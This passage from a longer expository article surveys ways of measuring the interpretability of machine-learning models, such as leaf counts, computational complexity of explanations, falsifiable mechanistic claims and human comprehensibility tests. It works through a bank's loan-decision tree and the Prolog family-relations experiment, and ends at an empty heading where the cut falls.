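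Plain counts also treat every leaf alike, regardless of how many applicants reach it. Suppose 40 of every 100 applicants missed a payment, another 40 have neither missed payments nor heavy debts, and the other 20 reach the job question. An officer then needs an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 questions per applicant. Adding a long branch for a very rare kind of applicant would increase the depth and the number of leaves but hardly change this average.

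The smallest decision tree is a single leaf that gives every applicant the same answer, such as "lend to everyone", so a size limit also needs Rüping's condition that the model be reasonably accurate.

### Whether people find smaller models easier

Fürnkranz and colleagues quote Michael Pazzani's 2000 complaint that "no study" had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only factor in comprehensibility. At least two later experiments are relevant to this claim.

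Huysmans and colleagues compared four forms of model in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011): decision tables, binary decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, in which a condition can combine several inputs ("twice the debts minus the income is above 10,000"). Participants classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. Decision tables did significantly better than the other formats on accuracy, response time and participants' confidence in their answers. Participants also voted them the easiest to use.

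The tables that did so well were "single-hit" tables, in which each case matches exactly one entry, so a reader can look up a combination of facts and find one decision. But Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues point out in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016) that all the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. People who work with trees every day might do better with trees. The result still shows that form matters for beginners, and that a bank can't assume a tree is the easiest form just because trees are considered readable.

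Piltaver and colleagues studied only classification trees and varied their structure. They used data on 101 animals, with attributes such as whether each animal has feathers or lays eggs, because the subject is familiar to everyone. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves. Sixty-nine people answered the classification questions, and 52 finished the whole survey: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts with doctorates and 7 other IT specialists. Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers.

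| Task | What respondents did | Correct answers | Mean time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classify | Used the tree to find an animal's class | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Found which attributes would have to change, stay the same or not matter for the animal to land in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Checked whether the tree agreed with a statement about animals | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
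| Discover | Found a rare property within a class, such as birds that don't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The strongest influence was question depth, which the usual size measures don't capture. Piltaver and colleagues use the term for the depth of the deepest leaf that someone needs to answer a question. In the bank's tree, a question about an applicant who missed a payment has depth one, however large the rest of the tree is. In the classification task, greater question depth significantly increased answer times in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated difficulty in 16 of 18. More leaves also slowed people down, but only when the question wasn't trivial.

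Neither had much effect on accuracy. In the classification task, people made so few mistakes that Piltaver and colleagues attributed them to random slips. A comprehensibility score, which is based on accuracy, would therefore have barely distinguished the smallest of these trees from the largest. For trees in this size range and respondents with this training, size affected how quickly people worked and how hard they found the task.

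Respondents also rated how comprehensible whole trees were. Across the 11 trees, the number of leaves correlated at 0.97 with the average difficulty rating, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.88 for the number of nodes, 0.57 for depth and only 0.17 for the branching factor, which is the number of answers to each question. This is good evidence for counting leaves, but it is limited to opinions of 11 small trees on one familiar subject. No tree had an average rating as bad as "difficult to comprehend", and Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending the result to much larger trees.

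They also proposed two measures that account for question depth. One sums the depths of all the leaves, which for the bank's tree gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9. The other sums the branching factors along the path to each leaf, which gives 18 because every question in the tree has two answers. Both allow weights, so that common or important cases count for more. The sum of depths correlated with the ratings at only 0.74. The sum of branching factors reached 0.90, or 0.94 when the researchers weighted each leaf by its share of the animals, but even the weighted version correlated slightly less well than the plain leaf count. This may be because the respondents were rating whole trees. An officer who mostly deals with common cases might care more about the weighted version.

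### Why size is not enough

Pazzani's objection to size as the only measure has held up better than the first half of his complaint. Alex Freitas made the same objection in his 2014 review of comprehensible models, partly because a count doesn't capture what a model's conditions mean to the person reading them. Piltaver and colleagues add that learning algorithms that only minimise complexity can produce models too simple to be either accurate or comprehensible.

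Their own survey supports the point about meaning. In one part, respondents compared pairs of trees side by side on a scale from −3 to 3. Over 90% found a tree with 4 leaves more comprehensible than one with 10, and the average preference for the smaller tree was 1.92. When two trees were the same size, respondents preferred meaningful attribute and class names to random ones by an average of 1.54. They preferred a coloured diagram to plain text by 2.31, so the way a tree was displayed affected these ratings more than removing six of its ten leaves. The preference for the diagram may be slightly inflated, because respondents had seen the same style of diagram throughout the earlier tasks.

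Comprehensibility also depends on the reader. In the discovery task, the experts answered 89% of the questions correctly and the students 64%. Both groups used the same trees, so the number of leaves cannot explain the difference. An officer who can apply a short rule may still not find it convincing, since Fürnkranz and colleagues found no evidence that people prefer shorter rules as explanations.

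Size is still a useful proxy. If a bank has two drafts of the same tree, with the same layout and wording, the draft with fewer leaves is probably quicker to use. The number of leaves is much less helpful for comparing a tree with a weighted sum, which has no leaves.

### How hard a model's decisions are to explain

Another approach allows that comparison by measuring the computation needed to answer questions about a model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) ask whether a formal definition would support rankings that many researchers take for granted, such as that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks.

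Their definition of *c-interpretability* compares kinds of model, such as all decision trees with all neural networks. One kind is more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if the question falls into an easier class of computational problems for the first than for the second.

One of their questions, called minimum change required, is how few inputs someone would have to change to get a different decision. Strictly, they ask whether *k* changes are enough and look for the smallest *k* that works. For simplicity, every input is a yes or a no.

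The bank's small tree is enough to show how this works. An applicant missed a payment, has heavy debts and has no steady job, so the tree refuses the loan. To find the smallest change, start at the bottom of the tree and work upwards:

1. At the job question, "no" leads to refusal and "yes" leads to a loan. Getting a loan from here takes one change.
2. At the debt question, the applicant can keep the debts and change the job answer, or change the debt answer and get a loan directly. Either way takes one change.
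3. At the payment question, "yes" always leads to refusal. The applicant has to change it to "no", which is one change, and then still needs one more from the debt question. The total is two.

So the applicant needs a clean payment record and either lower debts or a steady job. The procedure takes one short calculation per question in the tree.

The bank could also write the same model as a weighted sum. It would add 2 points for a missed payment and 1 for heavy debts, subtract 1 for a steady job, and refuse anyone who scores 1 or more. This agrees with the tree in all eight possible cases. The applicant scores 3. Removing the missed payment lowers the score to 1, which still means refusal, and removing the debts as well lowers it to 0, so the answer is again two changes. A shortcut is to start with the change that lowers the score most, which works because each change moves the score by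 a fixed amount whatever the other inputs are.

In a neural network, the effect of one change can depend on all the other inputs, so this shortcut fails. Trying every combination is easy with three yes-or-no inputs, which leave only seven other applicants to consider, but 40 such inputs give more than a trillion. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for neural networks. Roughly, this means that a proposed set of changes is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

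Barceló and colleagues also analysed the problem of finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision. For this applicant, that set is the missed payment alone, since the tree refuses everybody who missed one. Another problem they analysed is counting the ways of filling in missing facts that lead to a given decision. If the bank knows only that someone has heavy debts, there are four possible combinations of the other two facts, and three of them lead to refusal.

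| Question | Decision trees | Weighted sums | Neural networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest changes that alter the decision | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Whether given facts guarantee the decision | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of completions with a given decision | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

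"Polynomial time" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which computer scientists conventionally treat as manageable. They believe that problems with the other labels cannot be solved in polynomial time. Σ₂ᵖ is a harder class than NP, and #P is the counterpart of NP for counting problems.

The results mostly match the folklore. Trees are more c-interpretable than neural networks on all four questions, and weighted sums are on three. The exception is counting, but weighted sums have an advantage there that the complexity labels don't show, because a computer can efficiently approximate the count for a weighted sum but, under standard assumptions, not for a neural network. Trees and weighted sums can't be ranked overall, because the smallest sufficient set of facts is easier to find in a weighted sum, while completions are easier to count in a tree.

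These labels don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the problems are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Using a finer analysis and another unproved assumption, Barceló and colleagues prove that certain networks with 6 layers are more c-interpretable than similar ones with 36. The theorem applies only to large differences in depth, so it can't rank a 6-layer network against a 7-layer one.

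### What the complexity results leave open

Later researchers have applied this approach to more kinds of models and explanations. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), Bassan and colleagues studied ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. Explaining a small number of combined decision trees remains tractable, but explaining even a small, fixed number of combined linear models does not, even though each linear model is easy to explain by itself. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) examines additive models, which add up a separate score for each input and which many researchers regard as interpretable. It reports that how hard they are to explain depends on the kind of inputs, the components of the model and the kind of explanation wanted.

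Barceló and colleagues' counting question treats every combination of inputs as equally likely, including implausible ones such as an 18-year-old with a 30-year credit history. *Hard to Explain* (2024) adds the distribution of realistic inputs to the analysis and finds that it can change how difficult an explanation is to compute. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) requires a set of facts only to make the decision sufficiently likely, not to guarantee it, and gives an efficient method for an approximate version of the problem in linear models. The original ranking of trees, weighted sums and networks still holds, but only for the particular questions that Barceló and colleagues chose, a limitation they had already listed.

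A larger problem is that c-interpretability applies to whole classes and to the worst case within them. A neural network with three yes-or-no inputs belongs to the hard class, though anyone could write out all eight of its decisions. The easy class includes a decision tree with a million leaves and, provided its inputs are yes-or-no facts, the linear model with 2,000 weights from the earlier comparison of definitions. A computer can find the smallest change to that model's inputs in a fraction of a second by sorting 2,000 numbers, while an officer would need hours just to calculate one score.

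So the measure concerns a computer's effort, which can still matter to people. If software can reliably find the smallest change that would get an applicant a loan, the bank can include it in the letter. If the model is a neural network, the bank may have to settle for a change that works but isn't the smallest. The measure doesn't show whether the applicant understands the letter. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a comparison between a formal notion of interpretability and folk wisdom about a subjective one, and don't claim to have found the right definition.

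### Interpretability as a set of formal properties

*The Standard Interpretable Model* represents the user mathematically as an idealised person with a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of deciding how far each concept applies, and limited time or computing power. From this it derives three requirements, which resemble conditions in the other 2026 paper by Barbiero and colleagues. Unlike that paper, it gives each requirement a formula that equals zero when a model meets the requirement and is positive when it doesn't.

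The first requirement is that a concept in the model matches what the user means by it. To check this, the bank asks its officers which applicant in each of several pairs is more heavily in debt. The model's internal score for "heavy debt" has to rank each pair as the officers do, and the formula penalises every pair it reverses. Only the order matters, so the officers and the model can use different scales.

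The second is that the output depends only on concepts the user shares. Suppose a risk score equals 3 × debt + 4 × postcode risk, and "debt" is the only shared concept. The score's rates of change are 3 and 4. The formula squares these rates, so debt accounts for 9 out of 9 + 16 = 25, or 36%, and the violation is the remaining 64%. If the violation is zero, a small change that leaves the shared concepts alone cannot change the score, and this holds in any units. The size of a nonzero violation depends on the units. If the bank recorded postcode risk on a scale with ten times as many points, the weight would drop from 4 to 0.4 and the violation to about 2%, with no change to any decision.

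The third requirement limits the model to calculations that the user can reason about. If only straight-line relationships qualify, the risk at a debt of 30 has to be halfway between the risks at 20 and 40. A model that squares the debt fails, because 30² is 900, while halfway between 20² and 40² is 1,000.

Engineers can use these formulas to measure an existing model, add them as penalties during training, or design a model that can't violate them. Penalties encourage the properties but don't guarantee them. Barbiero's team also built language models with the third approach and found that they performed as well as equivalent opaque ones. They conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how people design models. The experiment supports this conclusion for interpretability as they define it.

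The proposal goes further than counting leaves, because it specifies a procedure and a result that counts as failure. But it still depends on human judgement. The bank has to collect its officers' judgements about debt before it can check the first requirement. It also has to decide which calculations officers can reason about, and no formula can determine this. For example, a straight-line model with 2,000 concepts passes the halfway test, so the bank would have to add a limit on the number of concepts.

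*The Standard Interpretable Model* defines interpretability relative to a particular user and compares changing the premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which produces a different but consistent geometry. A proof can therefore establish only that a model is interpretable if the officers resemble the idealised user, and an experiment is needed to test whether they do.

### Claims about mechanisms that an intervention could refute

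For large neural networks, researchers often make the narrower claim that some internal component has a particular function. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such claims should be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove them wrong. The paper follows Leavitt and Morcos's earlier criticism that pictures such as attention heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an input that a network weighted heavily, often build intuition without committing anyone to a prediction.

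A falsifiable claim about the bank's network might be that one internal unit represents heavy debt. An engineer could test this without human participants by switching the unit off and rerunning 200 past applications, half of them from people with heavy debts. If the claim is right, those applicants' scores should rise and the other scores should stay about the same. If every score rises, or none does, the claim is wrong or at least too simple.

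Lee and colleagues think many current claims would fail. An intervention may affect several behaviours at once, or change the output for one input but not for a similar one. Several components may also seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. Their main example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into a large dictionary of "features" that people try to name. In one case, researchers used text formatted as chat to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

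The paper uses an invented example to show why the choice of test inputs matters. Suppose that in the researchers' data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. They find a unit that makes a translation model choose masculine Spanish words. The unit could represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male", which would not. The researchers can't tell which from any experiment on the same data, so they need sentences about women doctors and men in other jobs.

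Interventions sometimes work, as with a model for reading knee X-rays that Lee and colleagues cite. The model bases its predictions on concepts chosen by specialists, and its performance improved significantly after experts edited its predictions. Lee and colleagues concede that such concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks.

Falsifiability is mainly a test of faithfulness. It can show that an explanation of a mechanism is false, which counting leaves cannot do, and a bank would want that check before putting the explanation in a letter. But an explanation that passes every intervention test can still be as useless to a loan officer as the printout of every number in the network.

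### The same tree with meaningless names

Relabelling the bank's small tree can make it harder to understand, yet the criteria of size, complexity and intervention give the same results. If the missed payment is called A, the heavy debts B and the steady job C, the tree still has four leaves and a depth of three, the refused applicant still needs two changes, and switching off a question has the same effect as before. The criterion in *The Standard Interpretable Model* does detect the difference, because A isn't in the officer's vocabulary, but only after someone has established what that vocabulary is.

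Piltaver and colleagues' respondents clearly preferred the meaningful names, but this was only an opinion, and they might have classified animals just as accurately with either tree. An officer whose files also used the letters A, B and C could apply the relabelled tree without mistakes and without knowing why the bank refuses anyone. The new names therefore do more harm if the bank wants its officers to understand the model than if it only wants them to apply it.

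Size is the easiest of these criteria to relate to human performance. The bank could give its officers twenty trees with different numbers of leaves, record their times and errors, and find the size at which performance drops. It could then screen new trees by counting leaves, as long as the layout, the wording and the kind of officer stayed the same.

A comparable experiment for computational difficulty is much harder to run. The theory predicts that trees are worse than weighted sums for finding the smallest sufficient set of facts and better for counting completions, so one could look for the same reversal in people's answers. But the theory is about how the work grows as models get larger. With three inputs, all of these problems are trivial for a computer, and models large enough to show the difference would be too large for anyone to do either task by hand.

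## Testing whether people can apply a learned rule

The bank could test whether the letters A, B and C make its small tree harder to use by giving the lettered version to some loan officers and the ordinary version to others, then counting their mistakes on new applications. *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, by Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, bases its definition of comprehensibility on this kind of trial.

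They modelled it on reading tests in primary schools. A child reads a short passage, answers questions about it and gets a mark for the proportion of correct answers. Muggleton and colleagues, who adopted the definition in 2018, reproduce a question from such a test. According to the passage, people long believed that chimpanzees were the cleverest animals after humans, but dolphins may be cleverer still. The child is asked which animals people think may be the cleverest. A child who only looked for the word "cleverest" might answer "chimpanzees" instead of "dolphins".

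### The grandparent program

In place of the passage, participants get a logic program, which is a list of facts and rules. Inductive logic programming produces programs of this kind. Here is a small one in the programming language Prolog, with the meaning of each line beside it:

| Line in Prolog | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| `p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).` | X has the relation p to Y if X has the relation p1 to some person Z, and Z has the relation p1 to Y. |
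| `p1(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).` | X has the relation p1 to Y if X is Y's father. |
| `p1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).` | X has the relation p1 to Y if X is Y's mother. |
| `father(john,mary).` | John is Mary's father. |
| `mother(mary,harry).` | Mary is Harry's mother. |

The words before the brackets are predicates, which name properties or relations. Capital letters are variables that can stand for anyone. The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma between two conditions means "and". The test question is whether `p(john,harry)` is true.

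To answer it, a reader has to find a person to substitute for Z, and Mary fits. John is Mary's father, so the second line gives `p1(john,mary)`. Mary is Harry's mother, so the third line gives `p1(mary,harry)`. Both conditions in the first line hold, so the answer is "true". A reader who notices that p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent" can instead answer from what they know about families, without working through the rules.

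### The score and its companion measures

In symbols, the comprehensibility score is C(S,P), the mean accuracy of a population S in using a program P on new cases. The full wording adds that testers draw the cases at random and that people answer "after brief study and without further sight" of the program. If n people take the test, and aᵢ is the share of questions that person i answers correctly, the estimate is

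C(S,P) ≈ (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

An answer is correct if it agrees with the program, even if the program is wrong about the world. A bank's rule could predict repayment very badly and still get a perfect score for comprehensibility if its loan officers applied it accurately.

Schmid and colleagues define four more measures to go with the score. Two depend on whether a predicate is public, meaning that everyone in the population already knows it (such as `father`), or private (such as `p1`).

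- Inspection time, T(S,P), is the mean time that people spend studying the program before they apply it.
- Predicate recognition, R(S,p), is how often people give the correct public name to a predicate that they see under a private name.
- Naming time, N(S,p), is the mean time they study the program before giving it a public name.
- Textual complexity, Sz(P), is the number of times that predicates, function symbols and variables occur in the program.

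The first rule in the grandparent program has three predicates and six variables, giving it a textual complexity of 9. The other two rules each have two predicates and four variables, giving them a complexity of 6 each. The total is 21, excluding the facts about John, Mary and Harry.

The predicate `p1` is only a helper. Without it, the program would need four rules, one for each combination of father and mother, and its complexity would be 36. Researchers call a learning system's creation of such a helper predicate invention. Schmid and colleagues expected people to score higher on shorter programs, programs they studied for less time and programs they could name. They also expected people who took a long time to name a predicate to get the name wrong more often.

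### The experiment with family relations

They tested these expectations in April 2016, in the first of the two experiments in the 2018 article. Eighty-seven cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück took part. Three did not finish, and the researchers excluded six more who had answered "don't know" to more than half of the questions. The remaining 78 had all passed at least a one-semester course in Prolog.

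The students saw a family tree of 17 people. They also saw four programs, always in the same order: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The ancestor program is recursive, meaning it refers to itself. X is an ancestor of Y if X is Y's parent or the parent of an ancestor of Y.

Each program came with seven questions. Five asked whether a relation, such as `p(bill,bob)`, held between two people. The other two asked for every X that made a statement such as `p(X,bob)` true. The students also had to suggest a meaningful name for p.

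The researchers varied three things. Some students saw meaningful names, while others saw `q1` for father, `q2` for mother and two-letter strings for the people. Each student got the helper predicate in two of the four programs. Some had to name p before answering the questions and others afterwards. Counting symbols in the published rules shows how much the helper changed the length of each program:

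| Relation | Complexity without the helper | Complexity with the helper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 |

Students whose program used meaningful names scored higher on all four relations, but the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05) only for grandfather, where the estimated gain was 1.55 questions out of seven (p = 0.03). For great-grandparent, the estimated gain was 1.12 questions (p = 0.069). The effect of the names for grandfather also depended on whether the program had a helper (p = 0.017).

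The grandfather result is also in doubt because, in both papers, the rule in the version with the helper doesn't define "grandfather". The rule `p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), father(Z,Y)` means that X is a parent of Y's father, so X can be a paternal grandmother but not a maternal grandfather. By this rule Matilda counts as Harry's "grandfather", while Jake doesn't count as Ted's, because Jake is the father of Ted's mother. This may only be a printing error, but if the students saw the same rule, some of those who gave the "wrong" name may have read the program correctly. Names therefore had a significant effect only on the relation whose results are hardest to trust. The effect went in the same direction for all four relations, though, which is some evidence that names help, as Piltaver and colleagues' respondents believed.

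Students who took longer tended to get fewer answers right (correlation −0.38, p ≤ 0.001). But time accounts for only about 14% of the variation in scores (0.38 squared), so a bank couldn't use it in place of the test. The researchers also timed students until they had answered all seven questions, so the figure covers both studying the program and using it.

Students who gave the relation p its correct name scored much higher than those who gave it a wrong name. The difference was significant for every relation (p < 0.001). The table gives mean scores out of seven, with the number of students in brackets. The last column gives the combined result for the three groups as a percentage, which is the comprehensibility score averaged over all versions of a program.

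| Relation | Correct name | Wrong name | No name | All 78 students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) | 81% |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) | 84% |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) | 89% |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) | 59% |

Recognising a relation may help people apply it, as with the shortcut in the grandparent program, but people may also recognise it because they have worked through the questions. Telling students to name the relation first did not raise scores in general, which suggests that naming it correctly is more a sign of comprehension than a cause of it.

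Many of the wrong names were also nearly right. For grandparent, they included "grandfather" and "grandson", which are too narrow. With meaningless names, a few students gave abstract descriptions, such as two people being "connected via an internode".

The helper predicate made no general difference. Schmid and colleagues expected it to help most with great-grandparent, where it shortens the program from 96 symbols to 24. Scores were higher with the helper only among students who saw meaningless names in the program and named the relation after answering the questions, and even there the result was marginal (p = 0.09). They count their hypothesis about length as partially confirmed, which seems generous given that the support comes from one subgroup.

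### Why length predicted so little

Great-grandparent had the longest program and the highest average score, while ancestor had a fairly short program and by far the lowest score. Some of this could be due to the fixed order of the relations, because students may have improved with practice over the first three and been tired or bored by the fourth, as Schmid and colleagues acknowledge. But the recursion in the ancestor program is also a plausible cause, since a person may have to apply the same short rule several times to get an answer.

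The lecture *Comprehensibility* (Muggleton, 2024) keeps the definition unchanged and gives another reason why length can mislead. It draws on the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's theory that people understand a sentence by building mental models of the situations in which it would be true. "Heavy debts and a missed payment" describes one situation, while "not both heavy debts and a missed payment" covers three: only the debts, only the missed payment, or neither. The second condition is only slightly longer but is harder for a loan officer to keep in mind.

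*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) added a measure of the effort of running a program. It counts one unit for each predicate, each variable and each character in a fixed value that a person has to process to reach an answer. In noughts and crosses, a description of the board counts as 10 units, one for the predicate and nine for the squares. Asking for a legal move counts as 12, the resulting pair of boards as 21, and confirming the answer as 1, so these three steps total 34. A recursive rule's score rises each time a person has to apply it again, although its text stays the same length. The measure is still a proxy, because the formula uses no data from people.

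### From answers to a comparison of two programs

Suppose the bank runs its own test with eight loan officers. Four study the small tree with its ordinary names for ten minutes, and four study the version with A, B and C. They then put the tree away and decide the same ten new applications. These results are invented:

| Version | Correct answers out of ten | Total | Comprehensibility score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
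| Ordinary names | 10, 9, 8, 7 | 34 of 40 | 85% |
| Letters | 8, 7, 7, 6 | 28 of 40 | 70% |

Fürnkranz and colleagues use the score to compare models, calling one more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. The officers made 6 mistakes with the ordinary names and 12 with the letters, so the version with ordinary names is more comprehensible by this definition.

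With only eight officers, though, the bank might have put the better ones in the first group by chance. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight for the ordinary version. If the names made no difference to any officer's score, 7 of those 70 choices would still have given the ordinary version a total of at least 34. Luck alone would therefore produce a lead this large 10% of the time, so the bank should test more officers before deciding.

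If the bank also wants a pass mark, whether 85% is good enough depends on what a wrong decision costs.

### Who takes the test

A score from Osnabrück students is weak evidence of how well the bank's loan officers would do. Before the main experiment, Schmid and colleagues tried their material on 16 computer science students at Imperial College London who had a strong background in Prolog and logic. Thirteen of them answered every question correctly, and most could name all the programs, whether or not they had seen meaningful names. The programs were so easy for this group that the test could hardly detect differences between versions.

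C(S,P) is defined for a particular population, S, so it has no value until someone specifies S. The bank can choose its own staff as S. Participants don't have to be programmers. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no programming background to sort fruit by weight with a balance scale, and tested them using an extended version of the measure. In a 2025 trial, Muggleton and colleagues analysed data from 144 people recruited online, who learned to look for faults in electrical circuits.

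However, those participants did not have to read Prolog. Once someone has translated a program into pictures or plain English, the score depends on the translation as well as the program. A bank that tests its officers on a plain-English version should therefore give them the same version at work.

Dropping the six students who mostly answered "don't know" is reasonable if they weren't trying, but it also removes people who may have found the programs incomprehensible. Each of the six could have got at most 13 of the 28 questions right, so including them would have lowered the overall average of about 79% by at least two percentage points.

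### Which questions they answer

For the grandparent program, the answer to four of the five true-or-false questions is "true". In the other two questions, the correct option is the one that lists two people. A student who ticked "true" every time and then picked the longest option would have scored six out of seven without reading the program. Guessing at random, without using "don't know", would give an average of three. Students who gave the wrong name averaged 5.04, so they probably understood something, but a habit of answering "true" could also have raised their scores.

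Drawing the cases at random, as the definition requires, would make this worse. The family tree has 17 × 17 = 289 ordered pairs of people, counting each person paired with themselves, and the first person is a grandparent of the second in only 16 of them. Someone who always answered "false" would be right about 94% of the time. Someone who always predicted approval would also score well at a bank that refuses very few applicants. A tester can solve this by drawing equal numbers of "true" and "false" cases at random and reporting the score a person would get by always giving the same answer.

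Participants may also score well because they already know the relation being tested. Every student knew what a grandparent was, so a high score may partly reflect knowledge of families. Schmid and colleagues say they want to test relations new to participants, and the second experiment in the 2018 article used an invented chemical relation. A bank could include applications on which the new rule and the old lending policy disagree, to identify officers answering from habit.

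### How long they study, and what they can still see

"Brief study" has no fixed length. The students worked at their own pace and took about five minutes over the first program, including the questions and the naming. Almost anyone might learn a small program in an afternoon, so two scores are comparable only if people had similar amounts of time. Reporting the time people spent inspecting the program before the questions began solves most of this problem, and setting a time limit, such as the bank's ten minutes, solves the rest.

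The phrase "without further sight" fits the experiment less well. The students first saw the facts, the tree and the program on one page. The next page showed all three again, with the first question or the request for a name. The students could not go back to earlier pages, but they did not have to answer that first question from memory. The experiment therefore didn't fully apply the definition it was meant to test.

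Showing the material again makes practical sense, because the tree came with 21 facts about who was whose parent, and few people could memorise those in a few minutes, especially with two-letter names. Students who couldn't see the facts might have failed because they forgot the family, even if they understood the program. A stricter design would hide the rules but leave the facts on the screen, just as a loan officer applying a rule from memory still has the applicant's file.

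Researchers have not settled on whether people should be able to see the rules during the test. Ai and colleagues left "without further sight" out of their 2020 definition, and Muggleton and colleagues included it in 2025. The bank should probably test officers under the conditions they work in, with the rules in view if they keep them on their desks, or without them if they have to decide during a phone call. Scores from the two versions of the test shouldn't be compared.

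### Applying a rule without knowing why it holds

A more basic objection is that people can follow a rule perfectly without understanding it, like an officer who has memorised the lettered tree or the person in Searle's Chinese Room. Fürnkranz and colleagues call the notion of comprehensibility behind the score mainly syntactic, and note that a model that gives everyone the same answer is very easy to comprehend in this sense. For example, the rule "lend to everyone" would score close to 100%.

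The experiment itself gives the objection some support. The 23 students who gave the grandparent relation a wrong name still answered about five of the seven questions correctly. Piltaver and colleagues' results also fit the objection, since their respondents classified animals almost perfectly with a tree but did much worse when they had to discover a rare property within a class.

One reply, which Fürnkranz and colleagues credit to a reviewer, draws on Johnson-Laird's account of language, in which understanding a text means being able to draw valid conclusions from it. A person who can work out from the program that Bill and Alice are Bob's grandparents has done that, and it isn't obvious what further understanding of *the program* they could lack. This reply works better for some questions than for others. Checking a single pair of people can be mechanical, but finding everyone who fits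 means using the rule in reverse. A test with more questions that require this reverse use would be harder to pass by rote.

A second reply is that knowing why a rule holds is knowledge about the world, which is separate from comprehending the rule. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* uses the words "explainable" and "explained" to make this distinction. A model is explainable if an expert understands what it means and how to apply it to new cases, but doesn't yet accept it as consistent with what the field knows. It becomes explained when the expert accepts it based on both its accuracy and that wider knowledge. The survey's example is Kepler's law, which came before any theory that accounted for it. Astronomers could use Kepler's description of how planets move long before Newton gave a reason for it, and it would be odd to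 say they had failed to comprehend it.

This defends the score only as evidence of whether people can use a rule. A low score is a warning whatever the bank means by "understand", because officers who keep misapplying a rule are unlikely to explain it well to applicants. But a high score doesn't show that an officer can defend a refusal or notice when the rule no longer makes sense.

Testers can partly check whether people understand a learned rule by asking them to give reasons. Ai and colleagues had players of a game like noughts and crosses explain their moves in writing, and graded the answers from 0 to 4. A player who only mentions that a move makes a pair reaches level 1. Level 2 requires every idea in the learned strategy, and level 3 requires them in the right order and without ambiguity. Level 4 requires the player to connect the ideas causally, for example by explaining that two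 pairs win because the opponent can block only one.

An officer who had only memorised the letters would do badly on such a test. But grading is harder for loans than for a game, where the reason two pairs win follows from the rules. The bank's tree doesn't explain why people who recently missed a payment are less likely to repay. The bank would have to get that answer from people who know about lending before it could grade anyone's explanation.

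## Testing whether an explanation improves human performance

A loan officer who applies the bank's tree without a mistake may still judge applicants no better than a colleague who spent the same ten minutes reading old loan files. The comprehensibility score can't show this, because it marks answers against the program. In 1988 Donald Michie proposed a criterion that brings in the colleague. It is the last of three criteria for machine learning, which Muggleton and colleagues restate as follows:

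- Weak: the system's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- Strong: the system also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules.
- Ultra-strong: the system also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than they would have done by studying the training data alone.

Most modern machine learning meets the weak criterion. The bank could check this by training a model on 1,000 past loans, then on 10,000, and comparing the accuracy of its predictions. The strong criterion depends only on the form of the output, so even a decision tree with a million leaves meets it. Only the ultra-strong criterion requires a trial with people. Muggleton and colleagues knew of no attempt to demonstrate it before their own, thirty years after it was proposed, which they attribute to the lack of a working definition of human comprehension.

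### Performance with and without the explanation

To turn the ultra-strong criterion into a number, Ai and colleagues subtract one average score from another:

E_ex = C_ex − C

C is people's mean accuracy on new cases after they study a set of examples alone, and C_ex is their mean accuracy after they study an explanation of what a learning algorithm learned from the same examples. The explanatory effect, E_ex, is C_ex minus C. The explanation is beneficial if E_ex is above zero and harmful if it is below zero. Otherwise, the explanation has no observable effect.

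Suppose 20 loan officers study 50 old loan files, including whether each borrower repaid. Another 20 officers study the same files along with the tree's rules. Both groups then predict whether the borrowers repaid 40 other past loans, and the bank checks their answers against what happened. If the first group gets 62% right and the second gets 71%, the explanatory effect is 0.71 − 0.62 = +0.09. If the second group gets 58%, the effect is −0.04, and the rules have made the officers less accurate.

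Small differences like these could also be due to chance in who joined which group. Ai and colleagues (2023) therefore call an effect beneficial or harmful only if it passes a statistical test, such as a t-test on the two means.

### Delta-interpretability

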